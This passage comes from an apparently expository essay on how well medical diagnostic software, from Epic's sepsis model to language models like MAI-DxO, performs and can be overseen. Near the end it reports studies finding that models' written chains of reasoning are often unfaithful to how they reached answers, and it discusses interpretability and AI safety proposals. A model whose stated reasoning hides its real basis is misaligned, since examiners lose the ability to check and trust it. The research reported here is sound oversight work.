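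Fitted weights also reflect the habits of the doctors who made the records. Epic's first version counted antibiotics as evidence of sepsis. In an invented example, the hospitals that supplied the data gave antibiotics to 60 per cent of patients with sepsis and 5 per cent of the others, so an antibiotic multiplies the odds of sepsis by 12. If 7 per cent of patients have sepsis, the probability for a patient on antibiotics is 47 per cent. Another hospital gives antibiotics before many operations, so 30 per cent of its patients without sepsis receive them. If the other figures are the same, an antibiotic there should only double the odds, which makes the probability 13 per cent, but the formula still gives 47 per cent.

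*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The researchers measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

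At the alert threshold studied, the program flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors had already given the other 660 the antibiotics that the alert was meant to prompt.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure came from the reference standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*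 that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

Hospital staff could see a score, recalculated every 15 minutes, and an information sheet with Epic's accuracy figures. Even a complete list of the weights would not have revealed the problem, because the weight for antibiotics could have been correct for the hospitals that supplied the data. Michigan had to test the system on its own patients to find the problem, as did the hospitals that adopted the Leeds program.

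Results varied widely elsewhere too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier outside tests, so at worst the program did no better than chance.

A hospital's own patients can also change. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives dataset shift as a possible cause, meaning that the model became less accurate because the mix of patients had changed. But covid-19 patients were often severely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, even if there were too many for the staff to handle.

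### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can retrain on its own records, much as a hospital could replace the disease frequencies in the Leeds program. The new version adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. This usually predicts better than a single weighted sum, but a reader can no longer look up one weight for each item.

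In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
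| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. At Emory's threshold of 37, the program would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's cases.

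Some of the differences in AUROC probably come from how many patients were obviously well. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the visits lasted about five hours or less. A program can easily give such patients low scores, which raises the AUROC without helping doctors with the difficult cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Across 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the program's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

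In the four-site test, the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the program is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as failures, as the Leeds group would have counted them in 1972, catching 60 per cent of the rest amounts to catching 42 per cent of all cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported how many patients were excluded, so readers can make this correction.

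They also had to give up another Leeds safeguard, withholding the program's output, because the hospitals already relied on alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert could help make a prediction count as correct. The researchers instead checked that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

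Dutta and colleagues ran the program for almost six months without showing doctors its scores. They then evaluated those scores against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The program and patients were the same each time, so a buyer who compares two products by their published AUROCs may only be comparing definitions of sepsis.

The silent trial also showed how much the program depends on doctors' suspicions. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers kept only the scores from before that order, the figure of 0.89 fell to 0.75. Excluding scores from after doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

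Only Epic's customers can get full details of how the company developed the new version. Even they could misread a score, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. At one threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the program caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

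### DXplain against two language models

Epic's program predicts one condition from structured records. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can read a doctor's description and suggest any disease. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 with DXplain, which by then had profiles of more than 2,680 diseases. The study used the versions of both language models available in March 2024.

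A language model's training data may include published test cases and their answers, a problem called contamination. If a model has memorised a share m of the test cases and correctly diagnoses a share a of the rest, its score is m + (1 − m) × a. A model that correctly diagnoses 60 per cent of the cases it has not memorised would score 72 per cent if it had memorised 30 per cent of the test cases.

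Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by using 36 difficult cases that three medical centres had given them more than 20 years earlier. As far as they could find, nobody had published the cases. An earlier trial, apparently the one that tested Iliad and QMR, had used the same cases. Each program listed 25 diagnoses.

| Correct diagnosis, out of 36 cases | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
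| On the list, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| On the list, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

DXplain did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The study kept several early safeguards. Six doctors from outside the DXplain team marked the findings in each case, and two members of the team translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. None of the eight knew the diagnosis. The case authors had supplied a list of acceptable names for each diagnosis, which left little room for generous scoring.

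Other features of the test also favoured DXplain. Its own developers ran the test, and its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, so the results can't show how it would handle a disease missing from its knowledge base. Doctors also had to do a good deal of work to prepare each case for DXplain, and they disagreed about what to enter. When the three doctors who read a case were asked for only the relevant findings, about 20 per cent of the findings chosen were chosen by all three, and about half by only one.

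The programs often succeeded on different cases. If each program is credited with its best result across all versions of a case, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one of the two language models listed it in six of the other nine. A doctor who consulted all three programs would therefore have had the correct diagnosis available in 33 cases, but among up to 75 suggestions.

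Feldman and colleagues could trace some of DXplain's failures to particular entries. Its profile for cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, lacked a relevant laboratory finding. DXplain also counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a diagnosis of a tear in the wall of the aorta. They gave no comparable account of what the language models missed.

DXplain has very probably lost its small lead. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested models on simulated consultations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a successor to the model compared with DXplain, got 74.2 per cent of diagnoses right, GPT-6 Astra got 87.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 90.7 per cent.

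### Case conferences, one question at a time

The case conferences used to test INTERNIST-1 have become a standard test for language models. Most studies give the model the whole case at once, whereas a real doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 conferences from 2017 to 2025 into an exercise that begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The person or program being tested then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis.

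A language model acting as gatekeeper has the full case, including the diagnosis, and releases only what someone requests. If a doctor orders a test that the published case never mentions, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the doctor was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, questioned eight, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

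Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three diseases, another picks the tests that would best separate them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes. Choosing tests this way resembles Pathfinder's method of suggesting the next feature, and Eric Horvitz worked on both systems. But MAI-DxO's language model produces the numbers for its ranking directly, with no table of probabilities behind them.

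| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3. The five roles raised accuracy by about three percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they cut the cost by 40 per cent. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

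Contamination probably does not explain these results. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system, and most of those cases appeared in journals after the models' training data ended. The models did at least as well on them as on the older cases. The same cases offer less protection when testing newer models, whose training data may include them.

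The comparison with doctors was less fair. All 21 were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or other online sources, where they could have found the published answers. Working doctors look things up and refer difficult patients to specialists.

Microsoft removed part of this disadvantage in a new version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 22 per cent for doctors without references and 36 per cent for doctors with textbooks and the internet. Lifting the ban therefore raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points, but closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and MAI-DxO.

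The new version still did not compare the system with specialists. The discussants in INTERNIST-1's test had named 81 per cent of the major diagnoses. They received all the findings and were scored differently, so we can't tell from their figure whether MAI-DxO would beat them. But it does show that the 22 per cent is low partly because of who took the test.

The 2025 study also included no healthy patients and no one with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a serious disease that a patient doesn't have. MYCIN's evaluation had the same gap.

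*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report on the *Science* paper by the Chinese outlet 字母榜, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated a nerve disorder. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach bypass and fruit-poor diet, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

### Emergency and primary care

Case conferences deliberately feature unusual cases, so tests on more ordinary patients matter more to most doctors. MAI-DxO also did well on records of American emergency admissions. 박 gives its accuracy there as 80 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in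 Boston.

Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested OpenAI's o1 model on emergency patients the hospital had treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they compared diagnoses at three moments, from the first assessment to admission, and that the model matched and often outperformed the doctors. The Calgary study of QMR had shown that timing matters. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 may be most useful early, when doctors have the least information.

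*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares eight physicians with several models on 150 simulated primary care consultations. Judges rated 20.7 per cent of the physicians' cases poor or very poor, compared with 4.7 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. The physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of tests and 61.2 for the first treatment, while Opus scored 90.3 and 86.6.

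On written and simulated cases, the best language models now diagnose more accurately than the generalist doctors they have been compared with, including doctors who can look things up. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies and found an accuracy of 52.1 per cent, well below that of expert physicians, but most of those studies tested models such as GPT-4, which are now several generations out of date.

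A model can get the diagnosis right without handling the whole consultation well. *KlinikeBench* also scores whether a model used the right tools and asked the essential questions. Claude Opus 5.5 got 90.7 per cent of diagnoses right but passed the strictest overall standard in only 28.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in 24.3 per cent. Following Chandrasekaran's 1983 advice to check the intermediate steps as well as the answer would therefore change how good these models look.

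### Language models as examiners

Blinded outside specialists graded MYCIN's prescriptions, but in many recent studies a language model does the grading. Nori and colleagues used o3, which also made most of MAI-DxO's diagnoses. It scored each diagnosis from one to five using rules that physicians had written, and a score of four or more counted as correct.

To check o3's marking, physicians working for the company marked 112 of the same diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. They disagreed with o3 about only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. This is good evidence that biased marking did not create a gap of 60 percentage points, but weaker evidence about small differences between two models, because a few lenient marks could change which one ranks higher.

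*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark all 750 answers that five models gave on case conferences. Opus 4.6 was not one of the models tested, but two of them were earlier Claude models. If it favours answers phrased like its own, its marking could have helped those two.

The concern has some support. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) draws on 9,217 answers that 160 clinicians had scored in seven studies. It reports that when leading language models scored answers, their scores often differed from the physicians' and from each other's. A smaller model, further trained on a few physician-scored examples, came much closer to the physicians' scores. But physicians also disagree with each other, as MYCIN's panel did, so a model trained to match one group's scores may still differ from another's.

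### Doctors working with a model

Doctors can do better with a model than without one and still do worse than the model alone. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for published case conferences. The model included the correct disease among its ten suggestions in 59.1 per cent of cases. Clinicians who worked with it reached 51.7 per cent, those with ordinary search tools 44.4 per cent, and those with no help 36.1 per cent. The clinicians must have left out some correct diagnoses that were on the model's list.

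Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, made a much broader claim in a medical journal in September 2026. They argued that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking part of medicine than either a doctor or a doctor with AI, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of their evidence came from simulations and some contradicted their argument. He cited a study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Pathfinder's builders had a similar problem when non-experts entered the findings.

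In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o, in everyday care at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

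AI Consult avoids some of the problems that kept doctors from using older programs. It reads the officer's notes during the visit, so nobody has to enter findings twice, and it comments without being asked. It cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without it.

The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 (2.0 per cent) in the other group. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a range from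 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

The officers' records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) when the officer had used the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at Penda, also found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. But an officer can improve a record by copying the tool's suggestions into it, whether or not the patient benefits. The later trial found no clear change in whether patients with fever received the right antibiotics, although it included few such patients.

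Officers often failed to act on good advice. The researchers examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. Experts considered 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 521 in which the officer had not followed the advice fully.

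This gives Emanuel and Khosla some support, but the trial had no group of patients treated by the model alone, and the model depended on what the officers observed. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with an abnormal heart sound. She heard it through a stethoscope, and GPT-4o could not have examined the child itself. When the tool checked the visit, it helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri said that without the tool she would have missed the defect and the child would have gone home.

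A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions, and Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend theirs. They also describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models are likely to reason better. GPT-4o was already an old model when they published the result in 2026. A hospital that adopts a newer model can't assume that the trial's findings on benefit or safety still apply.

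## Do explicit models give overseers an advantage?

The best language models very probably diagnose more accurately than any hand-built program, so any advantage of explicit models must lie elsewhere. Their supporters argue that they are easier to oversee. Every variable has a name that a doctor understands, and an examiner can compare each number with hospital records or a specialist's opinion. Someone can correct a wrong number without rebuilding the rest. A belief network also gives a probability with each answer, so a doctor can see when an answer is uncertain.

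The QMR-DT team used these advantages to trace an impossible diagnosis to one false zero, but only after a patient's case had shown that something was wrong. A later pneumonia example is better evidence for readable models, because researchers found the fault by reading the model, and ordinary testing would have missed it.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether computers could learn to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

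*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a project to predict pneumonia deaths decided not to use its neural networks on patients. Another method in the project learned if-then rules from the data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent such patients home without that care.

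The networks had almost certainly learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively, and nobody could have checked the networks for a rule about pregnancy. The researchers chose a logistic regression model instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

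Testing on more patients would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk would have looked accurate. External validation would have missed the problem too at any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way, and removing the rule could have lowered the model's score. The hospital needed to know how these patients would do at home, but the records showed their outcomes after intensive care.

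Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a learned model that people can read. It adds up a score for each item in the patient's record, plus scores for a few pairs of items:

log odds of death = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + scores for selected pairs

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. A score of 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, 46 for single items and 10 for pairs of items. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two unreadable methods. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model came close to the network's performance.

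The asthma pattern appeared again in the second graph. Two other graphs showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these, like the asthma pattern, came from earlier and more aggressive care.

Finding the fault was easier than deciding what to replace it with. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician and several researchers used an editing program on the same model to remove the effect of asthma. The edited model treats asthma as making no difference to risk, although Caruana and colleagues believed that asthma patients outside hospital face a much higher risk. The right number can't be estimated from the records because they contain few such patients. Some of the old effect may also remain in related items, such as wheezing.

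Readable names can mislead too. The records listed a heart rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The researchers discovered this from the odd shape of the graph.

The method becomes harder to use as a model grows. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model was as accurate as the best unreadable method, but it had 4,456 graphs. Caruana and colleagues examined only the six most important graphs for each of three patients. At a minute per graph, looking through them all would take about 74 hours.

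### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as age and blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

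Rudin objects that most explanations are simpler models built to imitate the original. Such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. One that matches the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can predict a model's answers and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a program that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation could match the program's predictions fairly well while naming race as the reason, which the program never used.

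Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret. By that definition, Babylon's belief network was a black box to everyone outside the company. Rudin doubts that the market will correct this. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict new offences, is about as accurate as three published rules based on age and past crimes, but a company could hardly charge customers each time they used those rules.

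Rudin's claim about accuracy applies best to records already divided into meaningful items. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but wrote in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Diagnosing a patient from a description in the doctor's own words may now be such an application, because explicit programs very probably can't match the latest language models at it. The pneumonia task is still a good example of her point.

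### Do users catch more errors?

The researchers who found the asthma rule had time to look for faults. Someone using a model to make a decision may not look as carefully. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on such users, with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

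All participants saw the same apartments and the same model predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight inputs. Those who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

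The other two experiments suggest that the formula had distracted participants. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual removed almost all of the disadvantage. A readable model may therefore need a separate warning about unusual cases, which the program could produce automatically.

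Two newer studies give mixed results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles. Those who could see how the model worked had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who could not, but the difference was not significant.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) is more encouraging. It studied concept bottleneck models, which first identify named features and then use them to calculate an answer. A user can correct a feature and see the answer change. Lay participants made more changes when the model had identified features wrongly, which suggests they noticed. They also reversed more of their changes, so they did not always know how to fix the errors they noticed.

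These participants were not doctors, and most had no reason to study a model in detail. The results cast doubt on whether showing every user the formula makes decisions safer, but they are weaker evidence against giving the formula to an examiner who has time and medical knowledge.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Suermondt and Cooper tested explanations of a belief network only on cases where its leading diagnosis was right. In a 2023 study described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when a program is wrong. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Half also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray the program had used.

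On their own, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The researchers also used deliberately biased programs, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These programs lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. Some maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia.

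Rudin had criticised this kind of explanation. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a program's answer but not how they affected it, and maps for two quite different answers can look nearly the same. A written statement that the program raises the probability of pneumonia for patients over 80 might have alerted more clinicians to the fault. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this, and it might not have worked, since people in the apartment experiments overlooked a fault stated in dollars.

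Other studies of medical images also suggest that heat maps add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

Even experts often accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

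| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, not a real program, so the study can't show how often this happens in hospitals. It does suggest that the tendency is strong and that an explanation would have to overcome it.

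### Can examiners trust a model's written reasoning?

MYCIN displayed the rules it had used. A language model can similarly write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call its chain of thought, but the answer may depend on something that isn't in that text.

Researchers can test this by deleting one step and checking whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a medical study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10 per cent of steps individually affected the answer. Deleting a step improved the predictions about as often as it harmed them.

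The models may still have used the other 90 per cent of the steps. Suppose a model writes that a patient has jaundice, then that the patient's bilirubin is raised, and concludes that the liver is diseased. Either step might support the conclusion without the other, so deleting one would change nothing even if the model had used both. The study also tested only three models, and only on multiple-choice questions.

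*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) audits two small models that had learned to write long chains of reasoning, one of them through medical training. Both scored no better than chance for faithfulness, and the pattern suggested that their written reasoning described answers they had reached in some other way. The models answered only 55 and 60 per cent of questions correctly, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models that doctors now use.

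Evidence from outside medicine is also mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or planted a hint and checked whether the model mentioned the hint. One study found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of hint. Another found that reasoning in ordinary use was often unfaithful. Faithfulness also varies with the task, so an examiner can't test a model once and trust all its later explanations.

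An examiner can still use written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If a model writes that a patient has no allergies and the record lists one, the examiner has found an error whether or not the claim influenced the answer. But error-free text is weak evidence that the model reasoned well.

Fluent reasoning may also persuade people who can't judge it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues. Lay people who saw explanations, including some written by language models, relied more on incorrect advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. The paper also reviews wider evidence that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

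### Reading the network itself

Researchers can also look inside a neural network instead of relying on what it writes. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the usual view that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts and so can't be usefully named. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic researchers reported in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

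If these findings hold for other models, an examiner could start with named parts, as in a belief network. But researchers assign the names after training, so they have to test each name, for example by changing the neuron's activity and checking whether the output changes as the name suggests. A fairly small language model can have about 450,000 neurons, which would take 3,000 hours to review at the cancer specialists' pace of 150 numbers an hour. The examiner would still have to learn how the neurons work together, because parts that are each correct can combine badly, as some of Pathfinder's probabilities did.

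Some writers on AI safety argue that AI systems are hard to understand because of the size of the task, not because they are neural networks. A hand-built system of equal ability would need a vast number of entries, more than anyone could understand. Neural networks may even be easier to study, because they repeat a few simple operations and researchers can record or change any value inside them.

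The medical programs partly support this argument. QMR-DT would have taken about 300 hours to review, even though it covered only part of internal medicine. But a hospital that wants to predict deaths from pneumonia doesn't need a system that can also diagnose unrelated diseases and write letters. For a narrow task like this, 56 graphs were enough to match the accuracy of unreadable methods, and people found serious faults by reading them.

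### Who would check the new explicit models?

Several AI safety researchers hope to have computers build explicit models so that people no longer have to write them by hand. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system stays within those limits.

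The search for broken expectations in the oesophageal cancer network was a small example of this approach. But a proof of this kind holds only if the model of the world is right. In QMR-DT, a program could have proved that no man would be treated for a disease if the network gave him zero probability of having it. The proof would have been logically valid, but a man with primary aldosteronism would have gone untreated unless someone found the false zero.

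Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities that take all those theories into account. The system would not pursue goals of its own, and developers could use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

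The pneumonia records show why this could help. Under one theory, asthma protects patients, and under another, intensive care protected them. Suppose the first implies a 7 per cent risk of death at home and the second implies 25 per cent. If the system assigns the theories equal probability, it will report a risk of 16 per cent and can show that their estimates differ. An ordinary model fitted to the records would report only about 7 per cent.

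But the system can do this only if it generates the second theory and gives it enough weight. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to do much of the generating and weighting, so an examiner might be able to read the theories without knowing which ones the system had missed. The examiner could check calibration on questions with known answers, but the records don't show what would have happened to these asthma patients at home.

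Language models could also draft belief networks, which might save years of manual work. But a specialist would still have to review the draft and could easily overlook a missing link, as QMR-DT's builders did.

A second language model could do the checking faster, but it may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts. Pathfinder's evaluation had a similar weakness, because one man's opinions served as both the knowledge base and the standard for judging it. Better checks would use evidence that doesn't come from the models, such as counts from patients' records or comparisons of pairs of cases by outside specialists.

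Hospitals would also have to use the network for the actual diagnosis. If the language model made the diagnosis and the network only explained it, the network would be an imitation of the kind Rudin warns about. Diagnosing with the network would make the explanation faithful, but the diagnoses might be less accurate than the language model's.

### The American rule on reviewing the basis for advice

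American law gives companies a reason to let clinicians review a program's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but Congress exempted some programs in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, a program must meet four conditions to be exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
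- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
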